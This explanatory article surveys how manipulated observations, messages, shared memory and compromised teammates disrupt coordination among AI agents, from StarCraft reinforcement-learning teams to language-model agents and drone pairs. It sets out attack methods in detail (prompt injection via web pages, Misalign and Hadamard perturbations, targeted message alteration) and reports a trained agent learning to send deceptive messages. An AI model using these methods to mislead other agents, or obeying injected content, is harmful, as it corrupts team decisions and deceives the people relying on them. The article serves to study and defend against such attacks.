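# How manipulated inputs disrupt coordination among AI agents

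## Cooperating agents and the information they act on

An AI agent is a program or robot that takes in information and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions or messages affect one another, such as warehouse robots that share aisles, a convoy of connected trucks, or language-model agents that divide up a research job. Language-model agents make their decisions using a large language model, usually with tools and memory. Agents in these systems usually observe only part of their environment and also act on what other agents tell them, so anyone who can alter that information can mislead them. Perception-based manipulation means changing what agents observe or hear from one another, without changing their code, so that they act on false information.

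A team can fail in this way even if every member responds sensibly to what it received. This is one reason Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that securing each agent separately cannot deal with threats that arise from their interaction. Agents that never communicate still interact if they change the same environment, as traders do in a market.

### What an agent receives

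An observation is what one agent receives from the world at one step, such as a camera frame, a web page or a price list. A message is information that one agent sends another, which can be text, a few numbers, or the internal features of a neural network. Many teams also have a shared memory, such as a database or notebook, that several agents write to and read from.

The communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others. In teams of language-model agents, it often has a supervisor that hands out tasks, forms a pipeline in which each agent works on the previous one's output, or connects a group of peers who criticise each other's answers. The graph can also change while the team works. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a study of path planning for many agents, treats the graph as directed (A may be able to reach B when B cannot reach A) and lets it differ at every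 time step. Its agents exchange messages with their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, then all commit to an action simultaneously.

### A simple model of a team

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, set out a formal model that covers all of this. The world has a state $s$, which no agent necessarily sees in full. In each cycle every agent acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on all the actions together, each agent receives an observation, and each may then send a message. In slightly simplified notation, agent $i$ chooses its action at step $t$ by

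$$a_i^t = \pi_i(o_i^1, \dots, o_i^t;\; m_i^1, \dots, m_i^t)$$

where the $o$ terms are the observations it has had so far, the $m$ terms are the messages it has received, and $\pi_i$ is its policy, the rule that turns this history into an action. A second policy with the same inputs chooses what to send. The team gets a single score, the expected sum over time of

$$R(s^t, a_1^t, \dots, a_n^t, s^{t+1}).$$

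Current work on trained teams keeps this structure. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the policy outputs a probability for each action instead of a single action. Its inputs are still the agent's own history and the incoming messages, and the team still shares the reward.

The score depends on the true state $s$, but each agent's policy receives information about $s$ only through $o$ and $m$. An attacker who replaces $o_i$ with $o_i + \delta$ can therefore lower the score without changing the policy, the world or the scoring rule.

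Good joint policies are hard to find even when the agents' information has not been manipulated. Goldman and Zilberstein note that the general problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Designers mostly use approximate policies, often learned by trial and error. A policy learned this way can come to depend on regularities that held during training, such as agreement between teammates' observations.

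### Why a team needs compatible beliefs

Suppose two agents face two targets, A with health 50 and B with health 52. Each agent can remove 26 points of health per round, and both follow a sensible rule: fire at the weaker target. When their health readings are accurate, both agents fire at A and destroy it in round one, then destroy B in round two. Each target still standing at the start of a round does one unit of damage to the team, so the team takes three units in total.

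Now an attacker shifts agent 2's readings by 2 points each, raising A's and lowering B's. Both agents still follow their rules, but agent 2 reads 52 for A and 50 for B, so it fires at B while agent 1 fires at A. After round one, A has 24 points left and B has 26. Both are still shooting, so the team takes four units of damage instead of three.

The harm came from the agents' disagreement. If both agents receive the same false readings, they both fire at B, destroy it in round one, and take three units, exactly as before. A lone agent would also lose nothing from the false readings, because it needs two rounds to destroy each target, whatever the order.

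An attacker that can change each reading by at most $\epsilon$ can change the gap between two readings by up to $2\epsilon$, so it can reverse any ranking where the true gap is smaller than $2\epsilon$. In the example, changing each reading by just over 1 point would have been enough. Small changes can reverse only close rankings, where a lone agent usually loses little by choosing wrongly, but a team can still lose a good deal if its members choose different options.

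Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) build their attacks on this weakness in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, from a StarCraft battle benchmark, agents learn to concentrate fire on one enemy, typically the weakest. Changing each input value by no more than 0.04 could be enough to break this coordination. Andam et al. expect the same to hold when agents observe largely different things, because those agents still rely on common beliefs about the situation.

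Agents' beliefs can be compatible without being identical, and compatible beliefs don't guarantee success. Two agents that both wrongly believe the fight is over will agree with each other and still lose. Communication helps to some extent, because if agent 1 announces "A" and agent 2 joins in, they are no longer split. But it also gives the attacker a message to alter.

### Four points of entry

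The environment that agents sense is the easiest source of information for an attacker to reach. An attacker who edits a web page, posts a fake price or shines a light into a camera changes an agent's observations without accessing any of the team's computers.

An attacker on the message channel can forge a message between sender and receiver, so that agent 1 sends "A" but agent 2 receives "B". *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, also lists replaying old messages, suppressing them and delivering them selectively. Suppression needs no false content, and it would be enough to bring back the split in the two-target case.

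Shared memory adds a delay between an attack and its effects. A false entry can reach every agent that reads it later, and Baek and colleagues stress that this includes agents that never had contact with the attacker. Because these agents all read the same entry, they are likely to make the same mistake rather than disagree.

A compromised agent is already inside the team. The attacker controls its policy, and the other agents receive whatever it sends. The worst case is a Byzantine agent, which may behave arbitrarily and can tell different lies to different peers. (Byzantine fault tolerance is the name for agreement rules that survive a limited number of such members.)

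Manipulated input often causes harm far from where it entered. Baek and colleagues describe a case in which an agent picks up a malicious document from its environment. The document distorts the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and eventually triggers an unauthorised action. In a team the path can be longer because, as *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out, other agents may forward, summarise, amplify or store a message. A summary may well omit the message's source.

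Attack experiments have tested single agents more often than teams. Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 attack studies that had released code, data or similar material, and found that 16 tested a single agent and six tested teams.

### What the attacker can reach, know and change

Access covers what an attacker can read and what it can alter, and an attacker can have one kind without the other. Andam and colleagues study one attacker that reads the agents' observations and adds small changes to them but never sees their actions, and another that reads nothing and can only inject noise. They concede that even the second attacker must somehow be present in the system to inject noise.

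Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit queries and see the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the trained parameters. Usage is looser in practice. Andam and colleagues distinguish these categories by access to the policy's weights and architecture.

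NIST analyses white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, and a result of that kind is weak evidence of what a stranger with a doctored web page could do. Andam and colleagues add that an attacker who has obtained a proprietary policy's weights has arguably succeeded already. This applies less to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Access to the internals may also matter less for language-model agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) assumes nothing about access to the underlying model, because the attacks it covers work through the inputs. For these attacks, it helps to know about the agent's memory, tools and current task, some of which an attacker can infer by watching what the agent does.

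The remaining property is the size of change allowed. A perturbation is a deliberate change to an observation or message. For numerical data, researchers usually cap it by requiring $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no single number may change by more than $\epsilon$. They use this cap as a proxy for stealth, assuming that small changes escape detection. Text has no comparable natural measure, so researchers studying language-model agents may instead limit how many passages the attacker can plant, or require that every planted statement be true.

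### False facts, planted instructions and misleading truths

Manipulated content can contain planted instructions or false claims, and a defence against one may be useless against the other. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two versions of a web page that sells airline tickets for £100. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. If an agent wrongly treats this instruction as a command, the result is a prompt injection, which can also spread between agents through messages. The other version promises a 90% refund after three days. If the seller is lying, the page contains a false claim but no instruction.

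A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss the refund promise, which contains none. Schlichtkrull argues that true and false claims generally look alike on the surface, so the agent has to seek outside evidence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that follows no outside instructions can still go wrong by passing false data to a tool. It also notes that strictly banning outside instructions would make agents less useful, since they sometimes have to follow instructions they find, for example on how to use new software.

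Schlichtkrull tested 19 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on 60 scenarios in which a search returned a manipulative document and the agent had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. Without any protection, the models passed on between 61.7% of attacks (Claude Sonnet 4) and 98.3% (several models, including Cohere's Command A). Each agent worked alone, but in a team the summary could easily go to another agent.

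True facts presented misleadingly are the hardest content to screen. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, used GPT-4.1-mini to select and order truthful fragments about six news events so that they suggested a rumour without stating it as fact. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported the officer's death. The agent concluded that the officer was the first victim, which neither report establishes. The study tested 1,090 rumours on 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and twelve of the models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. A model counted as accepting a rumour if it judged that the posts supported it, whether or not the rumour was true.

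Much of the effect seems to come from how the posts are arranged. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure, with its rounds of sequencing and revision, reached 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% when a single agent wrote the posts from one prompt. Checking each post for accuracy would not have helped, because the error is in how the posts are linked.

### When a failure counts as induced

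Teams also fail without manipulation. Sensors are noisy, messages arrive late and language models make mistakes, so one failed run under attack is weak evidence that the attack caused the failure. An induced collective failure is a harmful group outcome that occurs when someone manipulates an input and does not occur in otherwise identical runs. Nothing in the two-target example is random, so a single pair of runs is enough to show that the false readings raise the damage from three units to four. Language-model agents can behave differently each time, so their failure rates have to be compared over many runs. If a team splits in 20 of 100 clean runs and in 70 of 100 manipulated ones, the manipulation raises the failure rate by about 50 percentage points.

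*AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI agents on security challenges, shows how to set up such a comparison, though for individual agents rather than teams. The trapped version of a challenge differs from the clean version only by the planted item and has the same intended solution. A separate check confirms that the trap reaches its intended channel. Without such a check, a team that never received the false reading would look robust.

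Most studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which an attack reaches its stated goal. Baek and colleagues compare three studies with different goals: achieving the attacker's objective in a simulated workplace, shifting exam answers to a prescribed wrong label, and recovering private details. They warn against treating these success rates as one measure. A high rate also doesn't imply that the attack harmed the team. If the goal is to make agents fire at the stronger target, an attacker who feeds both agents the same false readings succeeds in every trial, but the team takes no more damage than it did before the attack.

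## Attacks on the observations and messages of trained teams

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents repeats a task, every member receives the same reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts their neural networks to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Training is usually centralised, so the algorithm can use the full state of the game and every agent's data. After training, the policies stay fixed, and each agent acts only on its own observations and any messages it receives. In QMIX, a common algorithm, each agent's network scores every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score, or Q-value. During training, a second network combines the scores of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's total reward. MAPPO, another common algorithm, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Attackers can interfere with training,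 but they can also manipulate a trained team without access to the training process.

### One agent's observations

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a QMIX team in the strategy game StarCraft II by altering what a single agent observed. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its reward fell from 20 to 9.4. The remaining reward presumably came from damage done to the enemy. As far as Lin et al. knew, nobody had studied attacks on such teams before.

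Making the victim choose a different action is often harmless, since the second-best action may be nearly as good as the best. The attacker also can't use QMIX's estimates of team reward to find the most damaging action, because QMIX learned those estimates on the assumption that every agent picks its best action. Lin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two steps. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy for the victim, with the goal of minimising the team's reward. The teammates' policies are fixed, so the teammates can be treated as part of the victim's environment. The attacker then searches for a small change to the victim's observation that gives the harmful action the highest Q-value.

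The second step was harder than it would be with images, because each observation held only 96 numbers. Altering one number to raise the score of the harmful action tended to raise the scores of the other actions too, so Lin et al. searched for pairs of numbers to alter. They also penalised the adversarial policy for choosing actions that the victim's network rated far below its first choice, since the victim needs to err only at the steps that matter.

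The changes to the 96 numbers, which each range from -1 to 1, added up to 8.3 on average. Spread evenly, that would be about 0.09 per number, but the search concentrates on a few pairs, so some numbers probably changed by much more. The second step also used the victim's parameters, so this is a white-box result.

### Making agents disagree without knowing their policies

Black-box attackers often train a substitute policy on recorded observations and actions, because inputs that fool the substitute tend to fool the original too. Andam and colleagues present two attacks for cases where the attacker has too little information to build a substitute. Both target the agreement between agents instead of any one agent's choice of action.

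The Misalign attack needs the agents' observations but not their actions. Teammates in the same environment see related things, so one agent's observation is partly predictable from the others'. The attacker first records observations, for 5,000 time steps in most of the experiments, and trains a neural network $f_\theta$ to predict agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ from the observations of all the other agents, $o_{-i}$. The network's average error over the $n$ agents is

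$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{o};\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i \rVert_2^2.$$

The attacker then freezes the network. At every step of the real task, it looks for the small changes $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that make this error as large as possible:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{o}+\boldsymbol{\delta};\theta).$$

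The search takes ten small steps, each following the gradient of the error. A large error means the agents' observations no longer fit together as they did in the recordings.

The Hadamard attack works even if the attacker can't read the observations at all. The attacker only needs to know how many agents there are, how many numbers each observation contains, and what range those numbers can take. It adds a different pattern $\delta_i$ to each agent's observation and makes the patterns orthogonal, which means perpendicular when there are only two dimensions:

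$$\delta_i^\top \delta_j = 0 \;\text{ for all } i \ne j, \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta} = \epsilon \tilde{H}.$$

Here $\tilde{H}$ consists of rows from a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and -1s in which any two different rows have a dot product of zero. Row $i$ goes to agent $i$. The matrix's width is the largest power of two that fits into the observation, and the attack leaves any remaining numbers unchanged. It changes every other number by the full $\epsilon$.

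Suppose two agents must catch a target at (5, 5) together, and the attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.5. The smallest useful Hadamard matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, -1). The attacker scales these by 0.5, adding (0.5, 0.5) to the first agent's reading and (0.5, -0.5) to the second's. The dot product of the two shifts is 0.25 - 0.25 = 0, as required. The first agent sees the target at (5.5, 5.5) and the second sees it at (5.5, 4.5), so each ends up about 0.71 units from the target and one unit from the other agent. The catch fails if it requires both agents to be within 0.5 units of the target.

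Misalign would instead search for opposite shifts, to (5.5, 5.5) and (4.5, 4.5). On clean data both agents read the same coordinates, so a well-trained $f_\theta$ predicts that one agent's reading equals the other's. The error is then the squared distance between the two false readings, which would be 1 for the Hadamard shifts and 2 for opposite shifts, the most that the cap allows. Andam et al. didn't build Hadamard on opposite directions because three agents' shifts can't all be opposite to one another. Moving both readings to (5.5, 5.5) would send both agents to the wrong place together, but Misalign's objective wouldn't measure this harm because the error would be zero.

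The example also shows Hadamard's advantage over random noise. If the attacker chose each sign at random, the two agents would receive the same shift a quarter of the time, and in those cases they wouldn't disagree at all. This advantage should shrink as observations get longer, because two random sign patterns over 100 numbers are nearly orthogonal anyway.

Andam et al. tested both attacks on 22 simulated tasks, mostly against MAPPO teams. They compared these attacks with a white-box attack that lowers the probability of each agent's best action, an imitation attack that does the same through a substitute policy, and random noise. They tried several kinds of noise and reported the most damaging.

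| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents | Compared with the imitation attack | Hadamard compared with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (collecting food on a grid) | 10 | 3–4 | Misalign or Hadamard matches or beats it in 6 tasks | Consistently more damaging |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse | 6 | 4 | Misalign and Hadamard come close to it in 5 tasks | Consistently more damaging |
| StarCraft | 6 | 5–27 | Misalign beats it at many values of $\epsilon$ in 5 tasks | Little or no better in 3 tasks |

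In two of the StarCraft tasks, Misalign was almost as effective as the white-box attack, which uses the full policy. Hadamard's StarCraft result fits the argument about long observations, but its warehouse result doesn't, since warehouse observations (71 to 351 numbers) are about as long as StarCraft observations (82 to 285). Andam et al. offer orthogonality only as a heuristic, and its success seems to depend on some property of the task that nobody has identified.

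In the warehouse, Misalign grew stronger as the robots' field of view widened, because overlapping views make one observation easier to predict from another. But Hadamard did slightly better than Misalign when each robot saw only the squares next to it. 1,000 recorded steps were often enough for Misalign, and recording up to 100,000 didn't consistently help.

An attacker who wants to target fewer agents can also use the prediction network to pick those whose observations are easiest to predict from the rest, since these probably carry the information that most of the team shares. Misalign stayed strong as long as it targeted at least half the team. For the Hadamard attack, choosing targets this way rather than at random cut the team's return by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging, and by about 6 in the warehouse and in StarCraft.

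Some attacked teams finished the task but took much longer. In one foraging task, episodes became 6% longer at $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and 286% longer at $\epsilon$ = 0.75. In a real warehouse, such delays might be more likely than outright failure. Andam et al. didn't test whether anyone would notice the manipulated inputs or whether a defence would stop the attacks.

### Altered messages and the weight of honest ones

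Agents that communicate can pass on a manipulated input, but they can also outvote it. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, measured this in simulated groups of vehicles that share neural features. These are the numbers inside a network after it has partly processed its sensor data. Each vehicle combines the features it receives with its own to detect the objects around it. One sender was malicious and could change each number in its message by at most 0.1. Carefully chosen changes affected detection, but random noise of the same size did not. The table gives the average precision of the detections, on a scale up to 100, for two ways of combining messages in the receiving network.

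| Vehicles, including the attacker | No attack, mean | Attack, mean | Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

The attack gets weaker with more honest senders mainly because averaging dilutes the altered message. If one of $N$ messages carries a change $\delta$, the mean moves by $\delta/N$. With a cap of 0.1 on the change, the mean moves by at most 0.05 with two vehicles and by less than 0.02 with six. A median resists the attack better because one extreme value barely moves it, but it also discards information. With six vehicles and no attack, the median version scored 90.8, about two points less than the mean version.

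The damage depends on the size of the group and on whether the attackers coordinate, as well as on their share of the group. When half the vehicles were malicious and planned their changes together, the score was 7.6 with two vehicles, 28.3 with four and 35.1 with six. A plausible reason is that the honest vehicles in a larger group see the scene from more angles. Two attackers among four vehicles lowered the score to 28.3 when they planned jointly and to 39.0 when they didn't.

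These figures assume a white-box attacker. Tu and colleagues also tried designing the attack on a substitute network, but at first this only lowered the score with two vehicles from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks trained for the same job can encode the same scene in different numbers, so a change designed for one may have little effect on the other. The score fell to 72.5 only after the attacker intercepted real messages and trained the substitute to produce similar ones. An attacker who can't read the channel would therefore find this attack hard to carry out.

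### Which message to alter, and when

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, study an attacker that changes only some of the messages reaching one agent at a time. They assume full white-box knowledge and use it to rank the options. For each message $m_{ij}$ that agent $i$ receives from agent $j$, they measure how strongly the attacker's objective $L$ responds to each number in it, and add up the sizes of those responses:

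$$P(i,j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|.$$

The attacker alters the messages with the highest $P$. It targets the agent whose top messages have the largest total $P$, and attacks only when that total passes a threshold. Under the simplest objective, any change in the victim's action counts as a success. Standen et al. add an objective that pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value, and another that favours actions according to how much worse they are than the best one.

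The largest effect came at a simulated set of four road junctions with up to 20 cars, each choosing between stop and go. When the cars shared their raw observations, they had 0.14 collisions per episode without an attack. The worst-action version of the attack raised this to 18 by striking in about half the time steps. Older rules for choosing which car to attack and when did much less harm. One of them changed the victim's action in every step it attacked, but the cars still had only 0.16 collisions per episode. Because a car has just two actions, any change of action is the same under both attacks, so the difference must come from which car was attacked and when. The attack success rate was clearly no guide to the harm done to the team in this case.

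The choice of message mattered less. At the same junctions, with the worst-action objective, altering random messages did about as much damage as altering the top-ranked ones. Ranking helped more in some of the other games, and the full method beat the older rules in half of the 30 scenarios. More frequent attacks didn't always do more damage. When the worst-action version attacked in three quarters of the steps instead of half, collisions fell from 18 to 14.

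Standen and colleagues ran the same attacks on teams that used RIAL, an older method in which agents learn their own code, here with four possible messages. The worst-action attack left collisions at the large junctions at or below their normal 0.16, and the most damaging attack raised them only to 0.67. Having so few messages may limit what an attacker can do, or the agents may rely less on the messages they receive. In a navigation game without any attack, the RIAL team scored less than half as much as the observation-sharing team.

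Some attacks made a team perform better. In the navigation game, several attacks that altered messages in a quarter of the steps raised the observation-sharing team's reward from 1.56 to about 2.0. A well-trained team shouldn't benefit from false messages, and Standen et al. concede that this result undercuts their assumption that the agents' Q-values were accurate. Results from small benchmarks therefore call for caution, because part of the measured fragility or robustness may come from poor training.

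### A teammate that learns to lie

An attacker inside the team can use the messages its teammates already receive from it, so it doesn't need to intercept anything. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such an agent can learn to deceive without being told to. They trained cooperative teams in a grid world, then replaced one member with a self-interested agent that learned to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. In two of the three tasks, six agents earned rewards for visiting squares that no agent had visited yet. In the third, 16 agents had to reach assigned goals without blocking one another.

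The table shows the average return per agent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the cooperative agents and the second is for the self-interested one.

| Task | Fully cooperative team | Self-interested agent, unable to send messages | Self-interested agent, able to send messages | After the others retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
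| Coverage, divided map | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The silent version serves as a control that separates the harm done by messages from the harm done by losing a cooperative teammate. Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 112% to 229%. In the coverage tasks, the agent's gain roughly equaled its teammates' loss. On the divided map, it gained about 63 points from communicating, and its five teammates together lost about 64. In path planning, the agent gained about 20 points, but the other 15 agents together lost roughly 290.

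To check what the self-interested agent was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct the cooperative agents' observations from their messages. The network worked well on honest messages, but from the self-interested agent's messages it produced pictures that didn't match what that agent had seen, such as false maps of the area it had covered. The deception depended on competition. When the agents had no resources to compete for, being able to send messages made no difference to the results.

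### Misleading others by visible actions

Many trained teams exchange no messages, but their members still watch one another. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) control one member of such a team and use its behaviour to mislead the rest. The attacker can't alter the victims' observations directly and doesn't know their network parameters. It needs a simulator where it can practise against the victims and see the full state of the game.

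The adversary's training reward has two parts,

$$r_t^{\text{AMI}} = r_t^{\alpha} + \lambda I_t.$$

The first part, $r_t^{\alpha}$, rewards the adversary for damaging the team. The second, $I_t$, rewards it for influencing the victims, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. One network predicts how each victim will respond to the adversary's behaviour. A separate learning agent chooses a target action for each victim so that the actions together harm the team. $I_t$ is high when the predicted responses match those targets.

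Li and colleagues based their measure of influence on mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. Mutual information works in both directions, so it also rewards an adversary for adapting to its victims instead of changing what they do. The researchers removed the part that rewards this. When they put it back in one test, the attack did worse than a simpler method with no influence term.

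The attack was the strongest of those compared in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the adversary's movements split the team, so some units reached the enemy before others. The units then fired at different enemies instead of concentrating on one, a failure that altered health readings can also cause. Part of the damage in such tests comes from having one fewer useful teammate. The comparison with other adversarial agents partly controls for this, since those teams had also lost a member.

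Li et al. also ran the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the older attacks, the adversary drove off and the other nine gathered as usual, but under the new attack, one of the nine followed the adversary and gathered with it instead. The effect was modest, but it carried over from simulation to physical robots, and Li et al. believe this was the first real-world test of an attack of this type.

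### Retraining, and the attacker's reply

Retraining the victims works well against an attacker that doesn't change. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, the cooperative agents recovered to between 91% and 96% of their original return once they were retrained with the liar present. The liar's return fell below what it had been when it couldn't send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok left continued learning by both sides to future work.

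Tu et al. retrained their vehicles on attacked messages, computing a new worst-case change for every training example. With two vehicles, the score under attack rose from 7.6 to 83.4, slightly above the original score with no attack. Protection was weaker when vehicles faced more attackers than they had trained against. Four-vehicle groups trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one but 75.3 against three. Groups trained against three scored 88.5 against three, and lost less than half a point when nobody attacked. If this holds elsewhere, designers should train against the most attackers they realistically expect.

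Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, also let the attacker respond to the defence. One agent kept acting normally but learned to send messages that lowered the team's reward. In a game where three predators hunt prey together, this cut the return of teams using CommNet, a method for learned communication, by 40% in an easier version and 33% in a harder one. Xue et al. then trained a filter that flags suspicious messages and reconstructs what they should have contained, which brought returns close to their original level. When they froze the filter and let the attacker train again, it learned to send harmful messages that the filter had not been trained to correct, and returns fell by about 30% and 20% respectively.

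Tu et al.'s retraining may hold up better than Xue and colleagues' because it never relied on one fixed attacker. Tu et al. also strictly limited the size of the attacker's changes, whereas Xue and colleagues only penalised large ones. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to determine which of these two differences matters more.

As a defence, Xue et al. trained a population of attackers and filters against each other. In each round, both sides added a new policy that did as well as possible against the other side's current mixture. The resulting filters beat the ordinary ones in all six scenarios, by roughly 2% to 11% of the team's return. That is a modest gain for a lot of extra training, and it comes without a guarantee. Some defences that act on random samples of the messages can give a guarantee as long as most senders are honest.

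The newest work on retraining starts from the ties between agents. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly split a team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and measure how much the second influences the first. With $o$ for observations, $a$ for actions and $\tau$ for the history so far, this influence is the mutual information

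$$I(o_{t+1}^{G_1}, a_t^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid \tau_t) = I(o_{t+1}^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid a_t^{G_1}, \tau_t) + I(a_t^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid \tau_t).$$

The first term on the right measures how much $G_2$'s actions affect what $G_1$ sees next, and the second measures how closely the two groups' actions are related. During training, one attacker reduces the first term by setting the most informative parts of $G_1$'s observations to zero. Another attacker reduces the second term by changing actions. In a StarCraft example with one agent in $G_1$ and seven in $G_2$, the first attacker zeroed the parts of the agent's observations that showed its seven teammates, so the agent had to practise fighting without seeing them.

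Lee and colleagues report that teams trained this way handle a range of attacks and missing members better than teams trained with earlier methods. Agents learn from blanked observations to manage without information about their teammates. An agent that receives a plausible false reading has a harder problem, because it first has to notice that something is wrong.

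## False sensor data in robot teams and connected vehicles

Robots and vehicles usually process sensor data in several stages. A detector finds objects in a camera image or laser scan, other software turns the detections into positions and movements, and a controller uses the result to steer. A perturbation that would mislead a trained policy reading its inputs directly may disappear or grow in these stages. If the robot shares its results, any remaining error also reaches teammates whose sensors work correctly.

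### From one camera to the movement of a team

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, followed such errors through a pair of small drones that had to fly 0.9 m apart. Both drones watched the same landmark, a wheeled robot of known size. On each drone, an object detector (a version of YOLOv7, released in 2022) drew a box around the landmark, and the drone worked out its own position from the box. Its distance from the landmark is roughly

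$$z \approx f\,\frac{W}{w},$$

where $W$ is the landmark's real width, $w$ is the width of the box in pixels and $f$ is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. An attack that makes the box 20% narrower therefore makes the landmark seem 25% farther away.

The position then goes into a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of position and velocity by combining predictions with new measurements. Each drone sends its estimate to the other over Wi-Fi and steers to keep the planned spacing. Leaving out a term for the planned acceleration, drone $i$'s command is

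$$u_i = -\alpha \sum_j (\tilde p_i - \tilde p_j) - \gamma \tilde v_i.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the gap between a drone's estimated and planned positions, $\tilde v_i$ is its velocity error, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. The sum covers every drone $j$ whose position drone $i$ receives.

Suppose an attack adds an error $\delta$ to drone 2's estimated position. Drone 2's command changes by $-\alpha\delta$ and drone 1's by $+\alpha\delta$, so the error pushes drone 1 off course as hard as drone 2, even though only drone 2 was attacked. If both drones had the same error, the changes would cancel and the spacing would stay correct. Identical false readings were harmless in the two-target example for much the same reason.

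### Missing and false measurements

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani argue that only a few effects of an image attack matter to the rest of the system, however the attack is designed. If the detector misclassifies the landmark, for example as an aeroplane, the drone gets no position measurement. If the detector recognises the landmark but puts the bounding box in the wrong place, the drone gets a false measurement. An attack that produces many false boxes also slows the drone down, because it has to process them all.

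At step $k$ the filter first predicts the new state from the previous one, which gives $\hat x_{k|k-1}$. It then corrects the prediction:

$$\hat x_k = \hat x_{k|k-1} + (1-\beta_k)K_{\text{pos}}(y_{\text{pos}} - C_{\text{pos}}\hat x_{k|k-1}) + K_{\text{vel}}(y_{\text{vel}} - C_{\text{vel}}\hat x_{k|k-1}).$$

The $y$ terms are the measured position and velocity, and the $C$ matrices pick out the matching part of the predicted state. The gains $K$ determine how far each measurement moves the estimate. The variable $\beta_k$ is 1 if the position measurement is missing and 0 if it arrives.

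Suppose the filter predicts that the drone is 2.0 m from the landmark, the camera measures 2.4 m, and the gain is 0.5. Without the velocity term, the new estimate is 2.2 m. If the camera measurement is missing, the position term drops out and the estimate stays at 2.0 m. Velocity measurements still arrive, so the drone isn't lost immediately, but small errors build up until the camera finds the landmark again.

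The filter also calculates how uncertain its estimate is. In a test known as gating, it rejects any position measurement that is too far from its prediction relative to this uncertainty. If several measurements pass, the filter uses the one closest to the prediction. The uncertainty grows while measurements are missing, so the filter accepts measurements farther from its prediction. An attacker could therefore blind the camera for a while and then introduce a false position that the filter would have rejected earlier.

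### Sixteen flights with one attacked drone

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani attacked only drone 2. They injected the effects of an attack by hand instead of computing perturbed images, so the flights show what a successful attack does, not how hard it is to carry out. Each flight lasted 1,000 steps of about 35 milliseconds. The table gives 11 of the 16 flights. "Spacing error" is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the planned and estimated spacing after the first ten seconds, and "uncertainty" is the sum of the filter's uncertainty over the flight.

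| Manipulation of drone 2 | Spacing error (m) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 41 |
| 40% chance of missing the landmark, short gaps | 0.09 | 75 |
| 80% chance, short gaps | 0.10 | 232 |
| 95% chance, short gaps | 0.62 | 1,985 |
| 40% chance, longer gaps | 0.10 | 213 |
| 95% chance, longer gaps | 0.32 | 3,613 |
| 10 false boxes, 15% off | 0.12 | 40 |
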